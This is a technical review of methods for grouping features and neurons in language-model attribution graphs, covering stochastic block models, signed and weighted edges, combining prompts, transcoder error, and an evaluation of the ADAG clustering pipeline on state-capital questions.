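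A program looks for the best partition by local search. It starts with random groups, tries moving one node to another group or swapping two nodes, and keeps changes that lower the score. It repeats this from many starting points, because one run can end at a partition that no single change improves even though a better one exists. This is slow, and researchers mostly use the method on networks of fewer than 100 nodes. The acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned to 55 nodes would be small enough, but their 236-node version might be too large.

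The counts described so far also need edges that are either present or absent. Homogeneity blockmodelling, which Žiberna develops for weighted ties, instead looks for blocks whose ties all have similar weights. One version computes

inconsistency = Σ over blocks Σ over ties in the block (weight − block average)²

Suppose T1 raises "Austin" by 2 and T2 raises it by 1.5. Their average is 1.75, so the block adds only 0.125 to the total. If a feature that lowers "Austin" by 2 joined their group, the same block would add 9.5. The method therefore uses negative weights directly and needs no threshold.

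Žiberna compared the approaches on 13 students who had rated how often they borrowed notes from each other. When Žiberna converted the ratings to ties, some students ended up in what looked like the wrong group at each of the five thresholds tested. Methods that kept the ratings gave more sensible groups. This is weak evidence, because Žiberna judged the groups by eye on one small network. For features, squaring the differences could let a handful of very strong edges determine most of the partition. A second version uses absolute distances from the median, which should reduce that problem.

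### Fitting a stochastic block model

The SBM replaces the count of exceptions with a probability. Let n(r, s) be the number of possible edges from group r to group s, m(r, s) the number that exist, and p(r, s) the probability of each. The logarithm of the probability of the whole directed network, called the log-likelihood, is

log L = Σ over r, s [ m(r, s) log p(r, s) + (n(r, s) − m(r, s)) log(1 − p(r, s)) ]

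For a given partition, the best value of p(r, s) is m(r, s) / n(r, s), so the fitted probabilities are simply the entries of the group-to-group table. Full and empty blocks add nothing to the log-likelihood. On the toy graph, only the block inside {T1, T2} contributes. The network's probability is still 1/4, so

log L = 2 log(1/2) ≈ −1.39

The best possible value is 0. A program that counts self-ties as possible would give −2.25 for the same partition, because the group would then have four possible edges.

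The simplest way to find a good partition is again to move nodes one at a time. If T2 starts in a group with C1 and C2, and T1 is alone, the log-likelihood is about −5.73. Moving T2 to join T1 raises it to −1.39, higher than any other single move would. De Nicola and colleagues note that such routines can stop at a partition that isn't the best one, so people run them from several random starts. They also note that the routines return a single partition, which doesn't show how certain each node's group is.

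Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, describes two improvements. One is to find a good starting partition by beginning with many small groups and merging them, each time choosing the merger that worsens the fit least. The other is to sample partitions rather than look only for the best one. The program proposes moving a node to another group, always accepts the move if the new partition is sufficiently more probable, and sometimes accepts it if the new partition is less probable. Over a long run, it visits partitions in proportion to their probability. To avoid unlikely moves, it picks one of the node's neighbours and tends to propose a group that the neighbour's group often connects to. For example, if T2 is in the wrong group, its link from "Dallas" makes T1's group a likely proposal. The approach has worked on networks with tens of millions of edges, so an attribution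 graph is not too large for it.

Sampling matters because several different partitions can explain the same network well. Peixoto fitted a version of the SBM to a network of friendships in a karate club that later split in two. Three different partitions had high probability: a single group, a division into leaders and followers, and the two factions. The single group was the most probable partition, but partitions with more than one group together had about half of the probability. A researcher who kept only the most probable partition would have missed the factions. For model features, reporting how often two features share a group across many sampled partitions would be more informative than reporting a single partition.

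### Weighted edges and the meaning of zero

The model above uses only whether an edge exists. *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks* (Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset, 2014) extends it so that each block has its own distribution of weights. With a normal distribution, each block has a mean and a variance, and weights can be positive or negative. The groups then depend on how strong the edges are as well as where they occur.

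Discarding edge weights can make the correct groups impossible to find. Aicher and colleagues built a network with four groups, numbered 1 to 4, in which each edge's weight was close to the smaller of its two groups' numbers. Whatever weight threshold they chose, an ordinary SBM could recover at most three groups. *Nonparametric weighted stochastic block models* (Peixoto, 2017) found a milder version of this problem in real data on migration between 232 countries. A model that ignored the size of the migration flows put Costa Rica, South Africa and Finland in the same group as Austria and Ireland. A weighted model found more groups, most of them geographically sensible, and put the United States in its own group.

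Peixoto also tested the method on signed weights, using correlations between the votes of 475 members of Brazil's lower house. At the broadest level, the model divided the members into government and opposition. When Peixoto randomly reassigned the same weights to pairs of members, the best fit had only one group. The same shuffling would be a useful check on feature groups, because a method that finds several groups in shuffled weights is fitting noise.

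When a blockmodel fits edge weights, the likelihood can become infinite. This happens in the toy graph because every edge has a weight of exactly 1, so the best-fitting variance is zero. It also happens on real graphs when a poor partition leaves two small groups joined by a single edge, or by a few edges with equal weights. Aicher and colleagues avoid this with a prior, an initial assumption about plausible averages and variances. The prior has more influence on small groups, which have fewer edges to outweigh it.

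They also point out that a zero in the table of weights can mean three things: no edge, an edge with a weight of zero, or a pair that nobody observed. Unobserved pairs should be left out of the likelihood. Attribution graphs have a fourth kind of zero, because a feature in a later layer cannot feed one in an earlier layer. If T1 is in an earlier layer than T2, the edge from T2 to T1 is impossible, so it makes little sense to count it as missing. Without it, the block inside {T1, T2} has one possible edge, which exists, and the log-likelihood rises from −1.39 to 0. This change would remove much of the penalty on supernodes whose members promote each other.

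Pruned edges are harder to classify. They had a weight, so treating them as absent is slightly wrong, but treating them as unobserved discards the knowledge that they mattered little to the output. Fitting the blockmodel to the graph before pruning would avoid the choice, but would require handling millions of edges.

### Which assumptions do features break?

The methods differ in how much of an attribution graph they can use.

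| Method | Direction | Weights | Negative edges | Several roles per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by similarity | Yes, if incoming and outgoing ties are listed separately | Yes | Yes, but spectral clustering needs non-negative similarities | No |
| Generalized blockmodelling with present or absent ties | Yes | Only through a threshold | Only as a separate type of tie | No |
| Homogeneity blockmodelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
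| Basic directed SBM | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weighted directed SBM | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable distribution | No |

A weighted, directed SBM seems the best match in theory, but it assumes that edges are independent once the groups are known, and features clearly violate this. If a Texas feature is twice as active, the weights of all its outgoing edges double. Two features with the same role can therefore look different just because one is more active. Degree correction accounts for similar differences in the number of edges, but not automatically for differences in their weights.

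Overlapping roles break an assumption of every method in the table. Mixed-membership models, which Airoldi and colleagues introduced in 2008, relax it by giving each node a share in several groups. If θ(i, r) is node i's share in group r, the probability of an edge is

P(i → j) = Σ over r, s θ(i, r) p(r, s) θ(j, s)

The feature for Texas law and government might have a share of 0.7 in a Texas group and 0.3 in a legal group. Its edges to "Austin" could come from its role in the Texas group, and its edges to features about courts from its role in the legal group.

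This flexibility needs more parameters, and the gain is often small. Peixoto compared models by description length, where shorter is better. On a network of political books that people bought together, an overlapping model needed 1,931 bits and an ordinary one 1,938. In a wider comparison, the ordinary model was better for most of the real networks, especially the larger ones. An ordinary model can also represent overlap by giving each combination of roles its own group, although four basic roles can then require up to 15 groups. That is reasonable if many features share a combination, but a feature with an unusual pair of roles would be in a group by itself.

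Those comparisons covered networks unlike a language model's, and features may belong to several groups more often than political books do. For a single attribution graph, an ordinary partition may be good enough, because a feature that is active on two tokens already appears as two nodes, which can go into different groups. A partition is more of a problem in a network that combines many prompts, where one node represents the feature in every context.

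## Which network of features should be grouped?

Every blockmodelling method starts from a finished network, but researchers can build many different networks from one language model. They have to decide what counts as a node, how to treat negative and weak edges, and how to combine prompts. Each decision can change the groups even if the method stays the same. In the original toy graph, for example, "Dallas" feeds T1 and T2, "capital" feeds C1 and C2, all four features feed "Austin", and every edge has a weight of 1. T1 and T2 have a cosine similarity of 1, while T1 and C1 have a similarity of 0.5.

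### Building the network for one prompt

An attribution graph usually has one node for each feature at each token position. Suppose a Texas feature is active on "Dallas" and again on the last word of the prompt. On "Dallas" it responds to the city's name and feeds other Texas features, and on the last word it feeds "say Austin" features. The two nodes might have no neighbors in common, so a blockmodel could put them in different groups. Separate nodes are useful for explaining this one prompt, but they are hard to compare across prompts because the seventh token of one doesn't correspond to the seventh token of another. To compare prompts, a researcher can add up each feature's edges over all positions. This creates no loops, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, but it mixes the feature's two sets of connections. A compromise is to keep two nodes per feature, one for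 the final position, where the model chooses the next token, and one for all earlier positions.

Token position also matters when researchers group units by when they are active. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small model's weight matrices into simple pieces and clustered pieces that matter at the same token position. They point out that this clustering can miss mechanisms spread over several positions. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The piece that searches and the piece it matches may never matter at the same position.

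Negative edges change the result more visibly. If a feature N reads "Dallas" and lowers "Austin" by as much as T1 raises it, the similarity of T1 and N can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the researcher treats the sign.

| Treatment of negative edges | Similarity of T1 and N |
|---|---|
| Keep the sign | 0 |
| List positive and negative edges separately | 0.5 |
| Set negative edges to zero | 0.71 |
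| Take absolute values | 1 |

Absolute values are reasonable for finding everything involved in a behaviour, but they are a poor choice for finding roles because they would group the features that cause a refusal with those that prevent one. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values when they prune, so a researcher who wants signed edges has to take them from the original weights.

Some clustering programs accept only undirected networks. Dropping the arrows from the toy graph leaves "Dallas" and "Austin" both tied to T1 and T2, which raises their similarity from 0 to 0.71. The start and end of the computation then look more alike than T1 and C1 do. There is little reason to accept this when directed methods are available.

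Pruning can also change which group a feature belongs to. If it removes the edge from "Dallas" to T2, T2's only remaining tie is to "Austin". T2 is then equally similar to T1 and C1, at 0.71, so losing a single edge is enough to leave its group undecided. Ameisen and colleagues report that lowering the node threshold from 95 to 70 per cent cut the graph for the acronym prompt from 236 nodes to 27. Its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.58. This score is the share of the nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for, with more weight on influential nodes. Groups that appear at only one threshold probably shouldn't count as findings.

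Error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder missed, can distort the grouping whether they are kept or dropped. If they are kept, two features that receive input from the same error node look similar, even if the node passes different information to each. If they are dropped, a feature that gets most of its input from them seems to have almost none. This matters particularly for refusal. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not find out what had activated the refusal features. A method that groups features by their inputs would have had little to work with on that prompt. It seems best to run the grouping with and without error nodes and to report how much of each feature's input comes from them.

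The last choice for a single prompt is between direct edges and total effects. A total effect covers paths of every length, as the influence scores for pruning do. Suppose "Dallas" feeds T1, T1 feeds T2, T2 feeds T3, and T3 feeds "Austin". The similarity between T1 and T3 is 0 by direct edges, 0.5 by total effects, and 1 by total effects if the profile includes only tokens and outputs. Total effects would therefore help group chains such as the seven Copenhagen features that per-layer transcoders produced.

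Grouping features by their total effects can also merge successive steps. If a Texas feature and a "say a capital" feature both feed a "say Austin" feature, the Texas feature's total effects on tokens and outputs are more similar to those of "say Austin" (0.82) than to those of "say a capital" (0.5), even though the Texas feature and "say Austin" do different jobs. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and found that total influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges did. This is a good reason to measure importance by total influence, but it is weaker evidence about which features share a role. A researcher who wants to keep the steps apart may still prefer direct edges.

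### Why a family needs many prompts

Features can share ties on a single prompt by coincidence. For example, when a model refuses to write malware, features for malicious code and features for harmful requests in general may both feed into the refusal features, and the graph may not distinguish them. Adding a request for a poison recipe would distinguish them, because only the general features should be active on both prompts.

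Attribution graphs show only active features by default, so they can also omit members of a family when their being switched off matters. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for familiar people and facts switch off "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph does not show what suppressed them. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin". A set of prompts for finding refusal features should likewise include requests that the model answers and that resemble the ones it refuses.

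### Four ways to combine prompts

The simplest approach is to average each edge's weight over the prompts, counting it as zero where either feature is inactive. This gives one network that any blockmodel can be fitted to. However, an edge with a weight of 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages to zero. An edge that appears on only one prompt in ten shrinks to a tenth of its strength, so a threshold applied after averaging might remove it.

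A researcher could instead compute similarities separately on each prompt, and then average the similarity of each pair over the prompts where both features appear:

s̄(i, j) = (1 / n(i, j)) Σ s_k(i, j)

where s_k(i, j) is the similarity on prompt k, and the sum covers the n(i, j) prompts that contain both features. Prompts on which one of them is inactive no longer pull the score down. The price is that a pair with a similarity of 0.9 on one shared prompt scores higher than a pair that averages 0.8 over forty, so the researcher needs a minimum number of shared prompts. Pairs that never appear together have no score at all. That is a serious gap for families like "say during", whose members are active on different prompts.

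A multilayer blockmodel keeps the prompts separate but gives each feature one group across all of them. "Layer" here means one prompt's network, and has nothing to do with the layers of the language model. In a simple version, for a feature i in group r and a feature j in group s,

P(i → j on prompt k) = p_k(r, s)

Each prompt has its own group-to-group table, so a group's connections can differ between prompts. The model should treat features that are inactive on a prompt as missing from that prompt's graph, because their lack of edges there is no evidence about their role. With 20 groups and 100 prompts, the tables together have 40,000 entries, which is a lot to estimate from sparse graphs.

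If two "say during" features never appear on the same prompt and each prompt has its own table, grouping them doesn't worsen the fit, whether or not they do the same job. With one table shared across prompts, the fit depends on whether both features connect to the other groups in the same way. Of the methods that work from prompt graphs, sharing a table seems the best suited to feature families, as long as the prompts that share it use the same mechanism.

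The fourth option builds the network from transcoder weights instead of prompt graphs. These weights imply a fixed strength for the direct route from one feature to another, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. It measures how closely the source feature's decoders align with the target feature's encoder. Since millions of features write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, their directions overlap, and many pairs have large virtual weights by accident. These accidental weights, called interference, have no effect on the model's behaviour if the two features are never active together.

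Interference also occurs among strong connections. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together. A blockmodel fitted to raw virtual weights would treat those connections as real.

To reduce interference, they multiply each virtual weight V(s → t) by a measure of joint activity:

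W(s → t) = V(s → t) · E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target, and E is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, W is 0. If another pair has a virtual weight of only 0.1 but the fraction is 30, W is 3.

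The correction made the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. But it also gave high scores to many pairs with tiny virtual weights, so groups based on W partly reflect which features are active together, regardless of how they are connected. The correction also loses inhibitory connections. A feature that always switches another off has a strong negative virtual weight to it, but the two are never active together, so W is 0. This could remove the link between a familiar name and the "can't answer" features.

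Virtual weights work better on a narrow set of inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 addition prompts, most of the remaining connections made sense. They also found that "harmful requests" features receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. A researcher studying refusal could start with the features active on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests. But virtual weights leave out everything that attention carries between tokens, so they cannot replace prompt graphs entirely.

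### When prompts use different mechanisms

Combining prompts makes sense only if the model handles them in a similar way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Their networks have attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes, not features, but they face the same problem. The usual method scores each edge by its effect on the model's answer, averages the scores over a set of examples, and keeps the highest-scoring edges as a circuit. To measure how well the circuit does the task alone, they compute

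faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and "empty" means that every component takes its values from a different prompt. A score of 1 matches the full model.

A high faithfulness score for an averaged network doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found from addition alone, and 0.70 on the boxes, where the dedicated circuit had 0.60. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The model was using different mechanisms for the two tasks, and the mixed circuit contained both. Of its edges, 28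 per cent were in both dedicated circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

The same problem can occur within one task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall the first object in a list, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.93, but it fell to 0.27 for the eighth object. A one-way result is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other.

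To address this, they propose clustering the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they record which edges carry 99 per cent of the total attribution, and they compress each record to 20 numbers. They then group similar examples with k-means, a standard clustering method, and find one circuit for each group. On mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task, although the program had not seen the task labels.

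The results were weaker within tasks. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 87 to 100 per cent of examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The clusters' circuits clearly divided the two variants in four of these pairs, while circuits from random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters themselves in these within-task tests, because the program's own estimate produced too many.

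This is a strong reason not to average over a mixed set of prompts, but a fairly weak reason to separate them in this particular way. Researchers looking for refusal features could cluster their prompts first and fit a blockmodel to each cluster. But if the clusters follow topic, with malware in one and poisons in another, separate blockmodels would split a family of refusal features used for both. The researchers would still need to compare the groups across clusters. Prompts that express the same request in different words would help show whether the clusters reflect mechanism or wording.

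### Declaring the choices

With this many options, a researcher could keep rebuilding the network until the expected families appear. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper written for a mechanistic interpretability workshop, proposes a "graph contract" to prevent this. The public version is an anonymous review draft and reports no experiments.

The paper draws on network neuroscience, the study of the brain as a network, where researchers have faced similar choices for two decades. It recommends that researchers state what the nodes are, how effects become edges, what distribution of prompts they used, and what behaviour the graph is supposed to predict. They should also state how they handled signs, direction and thresholds, and name a null model, a set of randomised networks that shows what would appear by chance. These networks should keep relevant properties of the real graph,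 such as its density and the order of its layers. The paper argues that without these details, claims about a network's structure mainly reflect preprocessing.

*A Path Already Walked* also lists eight claims to test, each with a result that would count against it. One is that communities of model components match functions that people have labelled independently, such as copying or refusal. The claim fails if the match is no better than chance. This is a sensible test, but communities are groups of densely connected components, and features with the same role need not be connected. A test of feature families should apply the same standard to groups from a blockmodel.

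Declaring the choices makes a result easier to check but doesn't show that the choices were good. The paper therefore also recommends reporting how sensitive the results are to the threshold and keeping discovery data separate from validation data. For feature families, that means fixing the graph construction on one set of prompts and testing the groups on another.

### How closely does the graph follow the model?

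Even a carefully specified network can misrepresent the model. One reason is that attention is frozen, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token and not another. A feature that directs attention can therefore be very important but have almost no edges, and a blockmodel would probably group it with unimportant features or leave it out.

Tracing influence through attention patterns helps only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues note that when attention is almost entirely on one token, small changes barely move it. Gradient-based methods, which measure the effect of small changes, then tend to underestimate the effect of removing the source.

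The transcoder is another source of error. In 2025, the largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. They also made the same changes to their 18-layer research model and its corrected copy, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the error grew considerably over further layers. They froze attention in both models, so these figures exclude any mismatch in attention. A graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. Overall, they could predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later but much less well many layers later, so groups based on nearby effects are more reliable than groups based on long paths.

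Steering is only a partly independent check of the graph. With attention frozen, changing a feature is almost guaranteed to have the direct effects that the graph predicts, because the experiment and the graph use the same weights. Checking whether later features and the output also respond as expected is more informative.

A cross-layer transcoder can simplify a graph by leaving out a real mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer version did not. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the simpler cross-layer graph is less accurate.

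Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid a substitute model by dividing the original weights into pieces. Their model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, and used about 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces per token. With only the pieces judged important, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. The method balanced accuracy and simplicity better than transcoders when each had its standard training, but had no clear lead when they matched the training objectives.

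It does have an advantage for grouping. The number of active pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers increased the number available eightfold, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The size of a transcoder feature family may therefore depend partly on how many features the researcher chose to train.

The method also gives a condition for combining explanations of different prompts. If one set of pieces explains the first prompt and another explains the second, the two sets together should reproduce the model's output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues train for this by removing the combinations of unimportant pieces whose removal most damages the output. The result is only partly robust. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320.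 They don't yet know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single prompts to add up to an explanation of the whole model.

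## Has grouping by wiring recovered families that people found by hand?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an SBM or other formal blockmodel fitted to a language model's attribution graph, so it is unknown whether one would recover the families that people found by hand. The closest test is ADAG, an automatic pipeline that Arora and colleagues released in April 2026. It groups neurons by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they raise or lower. This information depends on the wiring but leaves out much of it.

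Other automatic methods don't use the ties between features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a language model sorts features by their descriptions and is told never to form groups for grammatical or structural patterns. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to additional test prompts. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) clusters graphs, but each graph shows which tokens occur together when a single feature is active, so it has no ties between features.

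Researchers have grouped units by their connections in much smaller networks. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, fitted a probability model in which units in the same group have similar chances of connecting to each unit in the neighbouring layers. They trained one network on data from three independent networks, and the model separated the three parts correctly. It still mostly worked when they added up to seven random links between the parts, but not with eight or more. The model ignored the signs of connections, but *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) took them into account. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, compared hidden units by their correlations with inputs and outputs instead of their connections, which is close to what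 ADAG does. Later work such as *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) looked for groups with strong internal and weak external connections, which are communities and not roles.

### The groups to recover

The hand-made groups come from the paper in which Arora and colleagues built attribution graphs from neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. From these they picked 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

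| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |

The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match is less surprising because the researchers knew those categories and left out 234 neurons. Steering gives better support for the groups. The researchers chose one multiple between −4 and 4 for each group and set the group's activation to that multiple of its normal value. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

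The distinction between the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups is slight, however. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. If an algorithm merged the two groups, its result would differ from the researchers' grouping but wouldn't obviously be wrong.

### How ADAG groups neurons

ADAG works on the same model and the same kind of question, with cities from many states. On each prompt it keeps the neurons whose estimated contribution exceeds 0.5 per cent of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. It then gives each neuron an attribution profile, a record of which input tokens drive it and which outputs it raises or lowers. The profile has two lists, with entries

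in(i) = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

out(j) = a · ∂y(j)/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the list of numbers that represents input token i, and y(j) is the logit of the j-th candidate answer. The derivatives measure the effect of a small change, with attention patterns frozen. They include the effects that pass through other neurons on the way.

Arora and colleagues had a good reason to look this far from the neuron. They took 128 random neurons from each layer and traced what activated them in web text. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. The neuron in the earliest layer that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half of the time.

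To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity p of their input lists and the cosine similarity q of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2pq / (p + q)

with s = 0 when p and q are both zero. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Two neurons that both read "Dallas" but push "Austin" in opposite directions score 0, however similar their inputs are. Watanabe had made the opposite choice in 2018, and treated two units as having the same role if one's correlations were an exact mirror image of the other's.

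ADAG then averages s over the prompts on which both neurons appear, with no minimum number of shared prompts. Pairs that never appear together get a score of 0, as if they were known to be different.

The last step is spectral clustering with a normalised version of the Laplacian R − S, where S holds the averaged similarities and R each neuron's total:

L_norm = I − R^(−1/2) S R^(−1/2)

This normalization divides each similarity by the square root of the product of the two neurons' total similarities, so a neuron that resembles many others has less influence. ADAG then applies k-means to the resulting coordinates. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, using 64 for the capitals questions.

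### How this differs from structural equivalence

ADAG also calculates the direct edges between neurons, but it uses them to draw the finished circuit, not to form the groups. In effect, it looks for approximate structural equivalence in a simpler network where neurons have ties only to input tokens and outputs. Two neurons can therefore score 1 even if they share no neighbours among the other neurons.

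ADAG's measure solves one of the problems with comparing ties, because an edge inside a family no longer affects the score. In the toy graph with an edge from T1 to T2, the two Texas features had a tie similarity of 0.67, and T1 and C1 had 0.41. Under ADAG's measure, T1 and T2 score 1 because all their input comes from "Dallas" and both raise only "Austin". T1 and C1 score 0 because they read different tokens.

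But like other comparisons of total effects, the measure can group together successive steps of a computation. A Dallas neuron and the Texas neuron it feeds would score 1 if all their input came from "Dallas" and both raised only "Austin". A real Texas neuron usually has other inputs and effects, and comparing several prompts may help separate the two.

### How the clustering methods compare

Arora and colleagues compared nine combinations of similarity measure and clustering method on the capitals questions. These are the results for six of them at 64 groups:

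| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering of the joined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

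(Both rows for the ordinary mean set negative similarities to zero.)

The variation in group size is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average, so it is 0 when all groups are equally large. A value of 3.05 would result if one group held about 39 per cent of the neurons and the other 63 groups shared the rest equally. By the same calculation, the largest group would hold about 53 per cent for k-means and about 90 per cent for the last method. A partition that puts most of the circuit in one group explains very little.

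The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. If a is a neuron's average distance from the other members of its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the table gives the average over all neurons. A neuron with a score of 0.19 is only 19 per cent closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. The groups therefore overlap a lot, and many neurons could probably have fitted in another group. With 16 groups, ADAG's score was 0.07.

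Opposing pairs are pairs of neurons in the same group that have opposite effects on every output in their profiles. In a group with many such pairs, the effects of steering would partly cancel out. ADAG's score of 0.0 per cent is useful but not very surprising, since the harmonic mean already gives these pairs a similarity of zero. The definition is strict, because a pair with opposite effects on only four of five outputs doesn't count.

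ADAG's method is the best compromise among the nine, but it isn't the best on every measure. Normalisation hardly changes the silhouette score of the harmonic mean, but it produces more even groups and fewer opposing pairs. Even groups are easier to read, though real families need not be equal in size. The six hand-made groups have a size variation of about 0.44, close to ADAG's 0.39, but they cover only 23 neurons.

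None of these measures tests whether the groups match the ones people found. A method that produced balanced, well-separated groups would score well even if those groups cut across the researchers' categories.

### What happens when a group is removed

The best evidence that some groups are meaningful comes from steering. Arora and colleagues set all the neurons in one group to zero and recorded the model's next-token probabilities on three questions, whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. Without steering, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas question.

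| Group removed | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| The group named after the relevant city and state | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |
| "State name bias" | Austin 94.1%, The 2.8% | Sacramento 74.2%, Los 14.6% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |

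In all three questions, removing the group labelled "capital city first token" makes the model give the state instead of the capital. This effect matches the "say a capital" family that people had found, and because it holds for different states, it is the clearest case of ADAG recovering a feature family. The evidence is weaker on the Atlanta question because the model seems to favour "Georgia" anyway. Removing most other groups also left "Georgia" as the top answer, typically at 60 to 70 per cent.

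One neuron might account for much of this effect. In the earlier paper, Arora and colleagues steered a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions. If ADAG's group contains that neuron, steering the group would give much the same result even if the other members didn't belong there.

Removing most groups had little effect on the Dallas question. Of the 25 groups whose removal the paper reports, 22 left "Austin" between 94 and 98.4 per cent, and only "capital city first token" changed the top answer. This makes it less likely that removing just any set of neurons would change the answer. But it also means that steering provides almost no evidence about whether the other groups are correct.

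The group labelled "Dallas Texas" is harder to judge. Removing it cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, and most of the lost probability went to "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". So the group carries information about which state the question concerns, much like the hand-made "Texas" group. But judging by its label, it combines two families that people had kept apart. A method that compares only the two ends of the computation would probably combine them, because neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both depend on the word "Dallas" and both make answers connected with Texas more likely.

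ADAG also has separate groups for many other states and cities, such as "Los Angeles California" and "Georgia Savannah". These groups seem to have similar roles on different questions, so regular equivalence with suitable labels might put them in one family. ADAG cannot do this, because their neurons depend on different words and favour different answers.

### The missing comparison

*ADAG* does not report how far its groups overlap with the hand-made ones, in either the main text or the appendices. It uses hand-made groups only to test its written descriptions. A human expert and a language model each described eight such groups, and a second model used the descriptions to predict the groups' actual profiles. For inputs, the average correlation between prediction and profile was about 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the language model. For outputs it was 0.65 and 0.81, although the language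 model had 20 attempts at each description and the researchers kept the best. These results show that a language model can describe a good group once somebody has found it.

An overlap score would be easy to calculate. The 23 hand-picked neurons form 253 pairs, and the researchers put 41 of those pairs in the same group. One could count how many of the 41 pairs ADAG also keeps together and how many of the other 212 it separates, then compare both counts with those for random groups of the same sizes. The result would need careful interpretation, because the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups contribute only one pair each. ADAG also formed its 64 groups from questions about many states, while the researchers sorted neurons for a single question, so a low score might reflect a finer division rather than a mistake.

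### A larger model and an arithmetic task

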